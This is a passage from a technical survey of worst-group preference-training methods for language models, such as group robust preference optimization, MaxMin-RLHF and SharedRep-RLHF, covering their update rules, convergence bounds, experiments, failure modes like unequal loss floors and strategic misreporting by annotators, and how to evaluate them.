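The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF follows from these choices.

| | MaxMin-RLHF | Group robust preference optimization |
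|---|---|---|
| Group that training favours | Lowest average reward | Highest average loss |
| Reward models | One per group | None |
| Common scale for rewards | Needed | Not needed |
| Group's name in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Groups that want opposite responses | Share one compromise policy | Can get different responses |

Group robust preference optimization tries to make the policy equally good at predicting each group's choices, so it doesn't solve MaxMin-RLHF's problem of finding one policy that every group can accept. A group can also have a high loss because its members choose inconsistently, even if the policy already serves them as well as it can.

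The developer must also know each user's group after training. If a user doesn't state a group, the policy receives a prompt without one, which this stage of training did not include. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem because they used group labels only to compute the training loss.

### One update of the algorithm

The algorithm alternates between the group weights and the policy. The developer chooses a step size for each, $\eta_\alpha$ for the weights and $\eta_\theta$ for the policy's parameters $\theta$. Each update has four steps, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons:

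1. Pick a group with probability $N_g/N$ and draw one of its comparisons. This is the same as drawing a comparison at random from the whole dataset.
2. Compute the loss $\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$ and raise the group's weight:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta_\alpha \frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right).$$

3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the policy, using the new weight:

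$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\alpha_g \nabla_\theta \ell.$$

If the parameters leave their permitted range, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest point within it.

Suppose two groups have 80 and 20 comparisons, both weights are 0.5 and $\eta_\alpha$ is 0.1. The algorithm draws a comparison with a loss of 0.9 from the small group. Since $N/N_g = 5$, the exponent is 0.1 × 5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the group's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.45}$, or 1.57, to 0.78. After step 3, the small group has a weight of 0.61 and the large group 0.39. In step 4, the comparison's gradient counts 5 × 0.61, or about 3.1 times as much as in ordinary DPO.

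The same loss from the large group would have had less effect. With $N/N_g = 1.25$, the large group's weight would have risen only to 0.53, and its comparison would have counted 0.66 times as much as in ordinary DPO. But the algorithm draws from the large group four times as often, so with the factor $N/N_g$, equal losses raise both groups' weights at the same average rate. Any lasting difference in the weights therefore comes from a difference in average loss.

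DPO losses are never negative, so step 2 always raises the weight of the group it draws. A group loses weight only in step 3, when other groups have gained more. Because the increases multiply, the ratio of two groups' weights depends on the difference between their total losses since training began. This ratio keeps growing as long as one group has the higher loss.

In the main text, Ramesh and colleagues define the algorithm's loss as $\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, without the minus sign they include in their appendix and slides. Implementing the main text's version would reduce the weight of the worst-fitted group and train the policy towards rejected responses.

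The algorithm costs little more than DPO because it stores only one extra number per group. The developer still has to tune $\eta_\alpha$.

### What the convergence result covers

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible maximum loss if the loss on each comparison is convex in the parameters, never negative, and bounded in both size and slope. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters over all $T$ updates and $K$ the number of groups. The expected difference between the highest group loss at $\bar\theta$ and its minimum is at most

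$$2\sqrt{10\,\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2 \ln K}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Four times as many updates halve this bound.

The bound grows as the smallest group's share shrinks. Ramesh and colleagues also analyse a version that picks each group equally often and leaves out the factor $N/N_g$. Its bound has $K$ in place of $N/\min_g N_g$. For groups of 80 and 20, this term is 2 instead of 5, so the original version needs 2.5 times as many updates to guarantee the same accuracy. They still recommend the original because it is more numerically stable.

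The conditions hold when a developer trains only the last layer. Training more of the network makes the loss non-convex, so the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee is for the averaged parameters, but the published algorithm returns the final ones. A developer training a single layer can easily keep a running average of its parameters.

### A version with squared loss

When annotators judge each pair only once, DPO can overfit by endlessly widening the gap between the two responses. Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids this by setting a target for the gap. Its loss on a comparison is

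$$\left(h_\pi - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

which rises again if the gap exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. Ramesh and colleagues put this loss into the same worst-group objective.

If the developer trains only the last layer and the reference policy is uniform, the gap is a linear function of the parameters. For fixed group weights, finding the best policy is then an ordinary weighted regression with an exact solution:

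$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W \mathbf{1}.$$

Each row of $S$ is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, $W$ is a diagonal matrix that gives each comparison the weight $\alpha_g/N_g$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The algorithm computes each group's loss on all of that group's data, updates the weights and solves the regression again. The weights therefore have no sampling noise, and the developer doesn't need a step size for the policy.

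### Tests on simulated groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested both versions on a small artificial task with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons, repeated with 20 random seeds. In some tests, one group supplied 20% of the comparisons and the other 80%. In others, one group was harder to learn from because it compared each response with the nearest one, while the other group compared it with the most distant one. The baselines were plain training and training with importance weights that compensate for group size.

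| Difference between groups | Importance weighting | Group robust method |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | Almost as good as the group robust method | Slightly lower worst-group loss |
| Difficulty only | No effect, because the weights are all equal | Lower worst-group loss than plain training |
| Size and difficulty | Corrects only for size | Lowest worst-group loss |

Importance weighting is therefore nearly sufficient when groups differ only in size. In one variant of the size-only test, the squared-loss version of group robust preference optimization did exactly as well as importance weighting.

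Multiplying out the formulas shows that, in the main version of the simulation, both groups have identical reward functions, so their preferences do not conflict. The groups differ because the model receives their features in a different order but has to use one set of parameters for both. The task tests whether the method can balance two groups that compete for those parameters.

Another version of the test gave both groups the same features but different rewards. This made it harder, because the model could not distinguish the groups and had to rank responses the same way for both. Ramesh and colleagues also measured reward error, the reward a group loses when it gets the response the model ranks highest instead of the one the group ranks highest. When the groups differed in difficulty, the squared-loss version lowered the highest group loss, but its worst-group reward error was higher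 than plain IPO's, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The DPO version had the lowest worst-group reward error of all the methods. Developers should therefore check which responses a policy prefers as well as the highest group loss.

### Survey answers from five countries

The test on real opinions used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues used data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and split it into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For each question, they treated each country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one.

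They first fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to give the most popular answers. They then compared plain IPO with the group robust version over five random seeds. They prompted the model for the opinion of people in a named country, and it output the letter of an answer. Each run took about three to five hours on one machine.

The group robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst-fitted country than plain IPO, and a smaller gap in loss between the best and worst countries. During training, it shifted weight towards groups 2 and 5, which the model had predicted less accurately before this stage. The paper does not say which countries these are. If the numbers follow the order in which the text, appendix and slides list the countries, group 2 is Egypt and group 5 is Japan.

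| Country, in the order listed | Items | Share of the data | Importance weight for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 22.5% | 0.89 |
| Egypt | 570 | 22.4% | 0.89 |
| India | 376 | 14.8% | 1.35 |
| China | 309 | 12.2% | 1.64 |
| Japan | 712 | 28.0% | 0.71 |

On that reading, the country with the most data was among the worst fitted. Weights based on group size would have reduced the influence of both poorly fitted countries and increased that of India and China, which the model already predicted better. This would be the study's clearest argument for basing weights on losses instead. But Ramesh and colleagues did not include importance weighting in the survey experiment, so they did not directly compare the two methods.

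The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the results appear in charts without exact values. Egypt has only about 57 test questions, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Extra training seeds don't reduce this error if every run uses the same questions. The two methods also had different learning rates. Plain IPO's schedule responded to average validation loss, while the robust version's responded to worst-group validation loss. Some of the improvement may come from these differences in tuning.

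The loss is an imperfect measure of how well the model predicts a country's preferences. With $\beta = 0.01$, the target gap is 50, so every comparison begins with a loss of 2,500. An average loss of 1,600 would mean the typical gap was still about 40 short of its target. A question can therefore add a large loss even when the model already ranks its two answers correctly.

The experiment also does not show how the method handles disagreement within a group, because converting the original survey data into comparisons discards the size of each majority. A country that splits 51 to 49 on a question produces the same training label as one that splits 95 to 5.

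Ramesh and colleagues expect no significant advantage over standard methods when groups have equal amounts of data and are equally difficult to learn. They warn that improving performance for the worst group often lowers it on average or for the best group, and they offer a parameter for trading off the two aims. The method assumes that the developer knows the groups. When the groups are unknown, they suggest finding them by clustering the data or asking experts.

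### Extensions and an independent comparison

Group weights protect against a change in the mix of groups but not against changes within a group. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds protection against two such changes. Users may write different prompts from those in the training data, so training perturbs the model's internal representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most. The preferences of a group's members may also differ from the recorded labels, so the method assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels could be reversed.

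The effect of reversed labels is easy to work out. If $m$ is a positive DPO margin and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, the worst case is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(m) + \rho\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \rho m.$$

The extra term penalizes large margins. With $\rho = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 90%, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 100%.

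TPO also limits how far each group's weight can move from its share of the training data. If a group supplied 20% of the comparisons and the limit is 10 percentage points, its weight cannot exceed 30%. The developer must choose this limit, along with the limits for prompts and labels.

Jian and Yang report that their method matches or beats standard DPO and other robust versions of DPO when the test data differ from the training data. They also prove that, under conditions that again include training only a linear layer, the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as roughly $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Because this bound depends on the smallest group, collecting more data from larger groups does little to improve it, and halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons from the smallest group.

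Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, compared group robust preference optimization with three other training methods on questions about European financial regulation. They built the preference data from answers scored by AI judges and answers deliberately altered to contain errors, such as references to the wrong law. On 100 test questions, the group robust method and ordinary DPO produced more concise answers than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and had the most accurate citations of the fine-tuned models. They recommend both methods without singling out the group robust one. Their comparison shows that other researchers can use the method successfully on a different task, but it included no groups of people whose preferences the method could balance.

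## How worst-group objectives collapse, and what prevents it

Worst-group objectives let a single group largely determine the training updates, so they depend on picking the right one. A group can have the highest loss because its labels are inconsistent, or the lowest reward because the estimate rests on very few comparisons. The model can also memorize a group's labels, which makes the group look well served, and members can misreport what they want to make their group look badly served. Even with the right group, training can greatly reduce quality for other groups in exchange for a tiny improvement. Most of these failures show up in the training logs if the developer records each group's loss and weight separately.

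### Unequal loss floors

Suppose the members of one group prefer the same response in each pair but record the opposite choice 40% of the time. The best a model can do is predict their usual choice with a probability of 60%, which gives a loss of

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673.$$

This is the group's loss floor. If the members of another group record the opposite choice only 5% of the time, their floor is 0.199. Neither more training nor more weight can reduce a group's loss below its floor.

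Group robust preference optimization increases the noisy group's weight because its loss floor is higher, as if the group were undertrained. On average, each update adds the step size times a group's loss to the logarithm of its weight. With a step size of 0.1 and both groups at their floors, the noisy group goes from 50% of the weight to 62% after 10 updates, 91% after 50 and 99% after 100. With a step size of 0.01, it still reaches 99%, but after 1,000 updates.

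The consistent group's loss can then rise from 0.199 to 0.673 without raising the highest loss. At 0.673, the model predicts that group's usual choice with 51% probability instead of 95%. The weights also recover slowly, because they depend on all the losses since training began. If the consistent group's loss jumped to 0.9 after those 100 updates, its weight would take about 210 more updates to return to half. If the jump came after 1,000 updates at the floors, it would take about 2,100.

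In the logs, a developer would see collapse as one group's weight approaching 1 while its loss stays flat and another group's loss climbs. If the loss of the group with the higher weight is still falling, the extra weight may be working as intended.

Squared loss has the same problem. If a share $\rho$ of a group's labels are reversed, the group's minimum loss is $\rho(1-\rho)/\beta^2$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value Ramesh and colleagues used in their survey experiment, the minimum is 2,400 for the noisy group and 475 for the consistent one, compared with a starting loss of 2,500. Their experiment could not reveal this failure because no country's labels contradicted one another.

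In MaxMin-RLHF, inconsistent labels shrink a group's reward differences. Whether the group then counts as worst off depends on how the developer normalizes the rewards.

### Comparing excess loss

The remedy is to compare how far each group's loss is above the lowest loss $L_g^*$ that any available model could reach on that group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big[L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\big].$$

For example, suppose the two groups are equally large and the model must make one prediction for both. The consistent group chooses response A 95% of the time and the noisy group chooses it 60% of the time, so both prefer A.

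| Objective | Predicted chance of A | Excess loss, consistent group | Excess loss, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 77.5% | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| Lowest maximum loss | 60.0% | 0.333 | 0 |
| Lowest maximum excess loss | 79.5% | 0.099 | 0.099 |

Minimizing the highest loss makes the model fit the noisy group's preferences exactly, which reduces the reward gap in favour of A from 1.24 to 0.41. Minimizing the highest excess loss instead spreads the error evenly across the groups.

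Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that the difference can be large. In their example, one data source has no noise and the other has a noise level of 0.25. Choosing the model with the lower maximum loss gives a worst excess loss of 0.21, while comparing excess losses directly gives 0.03. They also describe a case in which the lower maximum loss is arguably the better target, so subtracting the floor isn't always right. Subtracting the floor can also hide a problem with the labels. If a group's labels are inconsistent because its instructions were badly translated, its excess loss may look fine, so the developer should report the floors as well.

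Nobody knows the floors in advance. According to *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), Agarwal and Zhang fit a separate model to each group and subtract that model's loss as a baseline, which requires one extra training run per group. This baseline can be too low or too high. If the separate models memorize their training labels, every baseline is close to zero and the excess loss is nearly the same as the ordinary loss. If the developer measures the baselines on held-out comparisons, a small group's separate model will be poor, so its baseline will be too high and the group will look better served than it is.

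Small errors in a baseline also accumulate. If one group's baseline is 0.05 too low, that group can never appear fully fitted. With a step size of 0.1 and both groups at their floors, its weight will be 148 times the other group's after 1,000 updates.

In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimate the lowest losses as part of the optimization. Errors in these estimates bias the gradients, but the paper shows that the bias stays under control when the loss is convex. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) gives an algorithm for smooth, strongly convex losses. Neither condition holds when a developer trains a whole language model. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* proposes another objective, which adapts to unknown noise. It is based on patterns in the model's errors that pure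 noise would not produce.

If several members of a group judged the same pairs, the developer can estimate the floor without training anything. If each member chooses A with probability $p$, two randomly chosen members agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 52% implies a 60–40 split and a floor of 0.673, and a rate of 90.5% implies a floor of 0.199. When some pairs are more contested than others, this calculation overstates the floor.

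### A worst group that is also small

Under MaxMin-RLHF, a group that supplied 1% of 10,000 comparisons gets a reward model trained on only those 100. Mukherjee and colleagues designed SharedRep-RLHF for this situation. It applies LoRe's structure to groups instead of individuals. A shared linear layer $B$ computes scores for $K$ traits, and each group $u$ has its own weights $w_u$ on those traits, which add up to one. The method fits $B$ and all the weights together, then trains the policy on the lowest group reward, minus a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't make training more cautious about small ones.

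Mukherjee and colleagues compared the method with MaxMin-RLHF on simulated groups. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were positive (70% of the score) and short (30%). The mathematics test used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Correctness made up 20% of each group's score, and the other 80% was for brevity in the majority and detailed, Socratic-style explanation in the minority. The table gives the minority's average score, and its last row is for a max-min policy trained on the true rewards.

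| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | GSM8K, MaxMin-RLHF | GSM8K, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | | | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On reviews, SharedRep-RLHF won at every minority share. About half of its lead at 1% remained at 20%, so scarce minority data cannot fully explain it. At the 1% share, the majority's score also rose, from 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF to 0.693 under SharedRep-RLHF. The majority was the worse-off group under MaxMin-RLHF even though it supplied 99% of the comparisons, possibly because the policy spent much of its training optimizing a badly estimated minority reward, which would hurt both groups.

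On GSM8K, SharedRep-RLHF won at three of the five minority-data shares and lost at 15% and 20%. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with 5% minority data than with 1%, a drop about 30 times as large as the reported errors of 0.002–0.003. Those errors therefore probably greatly understate how much results vary between training runs, and leads of 0.03 or 0.04 are weak evidence. The larger gaps at 5% and 10% are more convincing. At 5%, the percentage of responses that beat those of the policy trained on true rewards, on the minority's own score, rose from 4.9% to 25.3%.

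A third test used prompts from HH-RLHF. The minority cared only about helpfulness, and the majority put 70% of the weight on harmlessness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority was the worse-off group here, so the method lowered the worst-group score it was meant to raise. With a 10% minority, the majority's score fell only slightly, from −0.221 to −0.244.

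### Does the error shrink with all the data?

Mukherjee and colleagues explain the advantage with two error bounds. For MaxMin-RLHF, the error in group $u$'s reward parameters is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/N_u}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group. For SharedRep-RLHF, they claim $\sqrt{d/N}$ for every group, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons across groups. A minority with 1% of the data would then have a bound ten times smaller than under MaxMin-RLHF.

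The claimed bound can't be right in general, because only group $u$'s own comparisons carry information about its weights $w_u$. If the group supplied no comparisons, the bound would still shrink to zero as other people labelled more, even though the data would contain nothing about what the group wanted. The mistake is in a step of the proof that sums errors over all groups. Each group has its own error vector, but the proof factors one vector out of the sum as if all groups shared it.

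A further problem is that the experiments had only two groups, with $K$ set to 2 or 16. With $K=2$, the shared layer can store each group's reward in its own column, so the shared form can represent any pair of separately fitted reward models. If the backbone is frozen, as the theory assumes, both methods have the same best-fitting rewards, apart from limits on parameter size. The gains must then come from how training proceeds. For instance, the extra layer may change what the model learns in the three to five epochs before training stops.

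Sharing restricts the rewards only when there are fewer traits than groups. With 50 groups, five traits and 768 features, each group would have four free numbers to estimate instead of 768. This would help a small group, which has few comparisons to estimate them from, provided that the shared layer had learned the traits that group cares about from the other groups' data. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test this case.

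### How many comparisons it takes to find the worst group

Training on the lowest reward also requires knowing which group has the lowest reward. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the larger of two numbers of comparisons is sufficient. The first is the usual number needed for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. The second is the number needed to identify the worst group, which, as noted earlier, grows with $1/\Delta^4$ for an entropy difference of $\Delta$.

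The fourth power comes from taking two square roots. The error in the rewards shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$. The proof bounds the divergence between the true and estimated ideal policies by a multiple of that error, then bounds the error in entropy by the square root of the divergence. That gives $N^{-1/4}$, so reaching an accuracy of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^4$ comparisons. But the bound on the divergence is loose. For small errors, the divergence is proportional to the square of the reward error, which would reduce the requirement to about $1/\Delta^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving $\Delta$ would then require about four times as many comparisons instead of 16. The theorem also relies on the faulty error bound, so it uses the total number of comparisons where it should use the number from the small group.

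When choices are near 50–50, the standard error of an estimated reward gap is $2/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons of the same kind from the small group. With 100 comparisons, it is 0.2. Detecting a difference of 0.1 at two standard errors takes about 1,600. If the group supplies 1% of all comparisons, the developer has to collect about 160,000 to get that many from the group, unless they recruit from it directly.

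Research on multi-distribution learning studies how much a learner gains by choosing which group to sample next. Let $d$ measure the flexibility of the model class, $k$ the number of groups and $\varepsilon$ the permitted distance from the best achievable worst-group error. With data collected in advance, *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) gives a lower bound proportional to

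$$\frac{dk}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the learner can choose, *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) shows that about

$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough, up to slowly growing factors. For $d = 1{,}000$ and ten groups, that is about a tenth as many. The formulas leave out constants, so they are useful for comparing strategies but not for setting a budget. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) explains the saving: nobody knows beforehand how hard each group will be to learn, so fixed quotas waste samples. It credits the adaptive strategy, called on-demand sampling, to Haghtalab and co-authors in 2022.

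Adaptive collection doesn't require retraining after every label. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) reach nearly the optimal total number of samples for $k$ groups in about $\sqrt k$ rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten groups, that suggests a handful of recruitment rounds. They also find that cutting the number of rounds much further would need fundamentally new techniques. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) lets the number of samples vary from round to round, which would suit a developer whose annotators are not always available. Its method needs on the order of $k\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

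Developers usually collect preference data before training, which costs more than collecting it adaptively. If they switch to adaptive collection, they should choose which group to collect labels from by excess loss, which is how far a group's loss is above the lowest it can reach. Otherwise they will keep buying labels from the least consistent group, even though its loss cannot fall any further.

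### Memorizing the small group

A large group weight makes memorization easier. If 20 of 1,000 comparisons come from a group with a weight of 0.5, each of those 20 counts 25 times as much as in ordinary training, and a large model can soon reproduce all 20 labels.

The weights then move in the wrong direction, because they follow training losses. Suppose the small group's loss is 0.05 on its training comparisons and 0.90 on held-out ones, while a larger group's losses are 0.30 and 0.32. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 0.1, the small group has only 8% of the weight after 100 updates, although the model does much worse on its held-out comparisons. A developer who looked only at training loss would think the run had succeeded. The developer needs to plot each group's held-out loss alongside its training loss and watch for a gap between them that opens in the small group first.

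The squared-loss version of group robust preference optimization doesn't prevent memorization either. A model can reach the target gap on each of the 20 comparisons and still predict new ones badly. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size at least keeps training from ignoring a group the model has memorized.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, address the cause more directly. A small sample may misrepresent its group, so they replace the group's loss with the highest expected loss over all distributions within a distance $\epsilon_g$ of the sample:

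$$L_g^{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta) = \sup_{P:\, D(P,\hat P_g)\le \epsilon_g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta)\big].$$

Searching all such distributions is impractical for a neural network. Their algorithm instead moves each training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for the distance moved, then updates the group weights and the model as usual. The model has to do well on points near each example, so memorizing the exact example is not enough. Konti and colleagues tested this with a small network on financial data. A developer working with text would have to move the model's internal representations, as TPO does with prompts.

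The radius $\epsilon_g$ should be larger for smaller groups. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) describe an earlier rule that sets the radius to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so a group with 20 examples gets twice the radius of one with 80. They consider the rule a heuristic and learn a separate radius for each group from held-out data.

Held-out losses are a better guide than training losses, but they are noisy for the groups that matter most. With 50 held-out comparisons from a group that is 95% consistent, the loss has a standard error of about 0.09 even for a perfect model. A developer who uses held-out data to set the weights also needs another set of comparisons to test the result.

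### Large average losses for small gains

A worst-group objective rewards any reduction in the highest group loss, no matter how much the other groups' losses rise. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.50 on nine groups and 0.60 on a tenth, and another has a loss of 0.59 on all ten. The second model is better under this objective, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower on one group and is 0.09 higher on each of the others. In the logs, the average loss rises steadily while the highest loss barely changes.

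Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of their trade-off parameter to future work. One simple way to trade off the two aims mixes the average and the maximum over $K$ groups:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac1K\sum_g L_g + \lambda \max_g L_g.$$

In the example, the first model wins unless $\lambda$ exceeds 0.89. The mixture in effect limits the group weights. With ten groups and $\lambda = 0.5$, every group keeps at least 5% of the weight and none gets more than 55%. A developer could also cap the weights directly. With a cap of 20%, training would minimize the average loss of the five groups with the highest loss.

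Shen and colleagues use a softer limit. They subtract a penalty on the squared distance between the group weights $q_g$ and equal weights, with strength $\nu$. As long as no weight reaches zero, the maximizing weights are

$$q_g = \frac1K + \frac{L_g - \bar L}{\nu},$$

where $\bar L$ is the average of the group losses. For the two groups with floors of 0.673 and 0.199, $\nu = 1$ gives the noisy group 74% of the weight. Below $\nu = 0.47$, it gets all of it. These weights depend only on current losses, so an early imbalance doesn't build up as it does in group robust preference optimization.

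Developers usually choose $\nu$ by training a model with each of several values and keeping the one with the lowest worst-group loss on held-out data. Shen and colleagues fold this search into a single training run. An inner problem fits the last layer to the training data for a given $\nu$, and an outer problem adjusts $\nu$ and the rest of the network to lower the held-out worst-group loss. Shen and colleagues prove that this method generalizes about as well as an exhaustive search.

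Learning $\nu$ this way leaves open how much average quality to give up, because the outer problem still minimizes the highest loss. Unequal floors also remain a problem, since the noisiest group will usually have the highest held-out loss too. The method is for classification, so reward modellers would have to adapt it. One extension could help when only some annotators have stated their group. It predicts the probability that each example belongs to each group and divides the example's loss among the groups accordingly.

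In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train against a distribution of trade-offs to avoid concentrating on one worst case. Their method, MAESTRO, trains a single policy to follow trade-offs written into the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, it draws these percentages from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. After each batch of responses, an adversary shifts the distribution towards the trade-offs with the lowest reward.

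Two features keep the adversary from collapsing onto a single trade-off. Training draws percentages from the distribution, so the policy still sees a range of them, and the algorithm clips the distribution's parameters. If two parameters had to stay between 0.5 and 5, for example, the average weight on either objective would stay between 9% and 91%. Lee and colleagues report that the method found the best set of trade-offs on most of their tasks and took about 9 GPU-hours to train, less than half as many as the fastest alternative. They also show that a fixed distribution is risky, because sampling mostly balanced trade-offs was sufficient for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness.

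MAESTRO weights objectives, not groups of annotators. A developer could substitute group rewards, but these would need a common scale. The adversary also sets weights by how low the reward is, not by how far it falls below what is achievable, so an objective on which every response scores badly would gain weight, just as a noisy group does.

### Gaining weight by misreporting

If annotators know that training prioritizes the worst-off group, they have a reason to appear badly off. In the earlier example, group A gains 2 from a short answer and group B gains 1 from a long one, each measured from the answer it likes less. The max-min policy gives the long answer two thirds of the time. Honest members of B choose the long answer in 73% of comparisons. If they choose it in only 62%, their reward model assigns it a gain of 0.5, and the policy gives the long answer 80% of the time. Group B therefore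 gets more of what it wants by understating its preference. If both groups do this, their labels become nearly random and the reward models learn almost nothing.

Group robust preference optimization can reward the same behaviour. Suppose two groups are 95% consistent and one starts answering 40% of comparisons at random. Its labels still favour its preferred response 77% of the time, but its lowest achievable loss rises from 0.199 to 0.539. If both groups are at their lowest achievable loss and the step size is 0.1, the group giving random answers has 97% of the weight after 100 updates. Comparing the groups' excess loss over their baselines removes this incentive, because random answers raise a group's baseline as much as its loss. A developer can check for this tactic by repeating old questions in each collection round and seeing whether a group becomes less consistent after its members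 learn how the weights work.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if no individual labeller can get a policy they prefer by misreporting their preferences. They show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximizes average reward is strategyproof. They also prove that one dishonest labeller can ruin the result of maximizing average reward. In their example, a labeller who disagrees strongly with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. This changes the average enough to make the policy choose responses that the labeller likes and the others don't.

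Full protection against strategic labelling can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classical result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule either always follows one fixed person or only ever chooses between two fixed options. With ten labellers, either kind of rule can lose 90% of the achievable reward.

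They therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each labeller's reward parameters separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median of each parameter across labellers. It then picks the policy with the best average reward under the least favourable values within those margins. The median limits how far one labeller can shift the result by exaggerating. Suppose five labellers' parameters for formality are −1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the first labeller exaggerates to −10, the mean falls from 0.2 to −1.6, but the median stays at 0.4.

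The guarantee assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for properties such as length and detail. The guarantee also requires a lot of data from each labeller. One term in the bound on lost reward grows with $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $k$ is the number of labellers, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. With 1,000 labellers, ten features and 20 comparisons each, this is about 700 before other factors, so the bound is uninformative for datasets like this.

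The median also works against the purpose of a worst-group objective. If 80% of labellers like formality and 20% strongly dislike it, the median does not reflect that dislike, whether or not the 20% are honest. A developer could take medians within each group and apply the worst-group objective across groups. This would limit one dishonest member's influence, but a group whose members acted together could still gain by pretending to be indifferent.

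## Testing the result and choosing an objective

A developer can see from training logs that a worst-group objective has collapsed, but not whether a successful run served people better than a simpler method would have. To find that out, the developer needs to test on people and comparisons left out of training.

### What to hold out and what to report

A developer needs two test sets. One contains new comparisons from annotators in the training data and measures how well the model learned their preferences. The other contains all the comparisons from annotators left out of training and measures how well the model predicts newcomers' preferences. *PEBS* splits PRISM by person, with 1,113 people for training and 278 for testing. Its reward model was 64.0% accurate for the held-out people and 68.3% accurate on comparisons from almost the whole pool, most of whom were in the training data. The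 two sets of comparisons may differ in other ways, but quoting only the higher figure would probably overstate how well the model works for new users.

To test a model with annotator-conditioned heads on held-out people, the developer has to fit each person's weights on a few of their comparisons, then score the model on the rest. The result depends on how many comparisons are used for fitting. In *PEBS*, rescaling rewards separately for each rater beat a single rescaling for everyone once each rater had given five ratings, but it made predictions worse with about three.

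The developer should report:

- accuracy for every person, as a distribution
- accuracy and calibration for every group
- the average over comparisons and the average over groups
- how members of each group rate the trained policy's responses

A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it favours a response with 80% probability. A simple measure of a group's overconfidence is

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\max(q_i,\,1-q_i)\;-\;\text{accuracy}_g,$$

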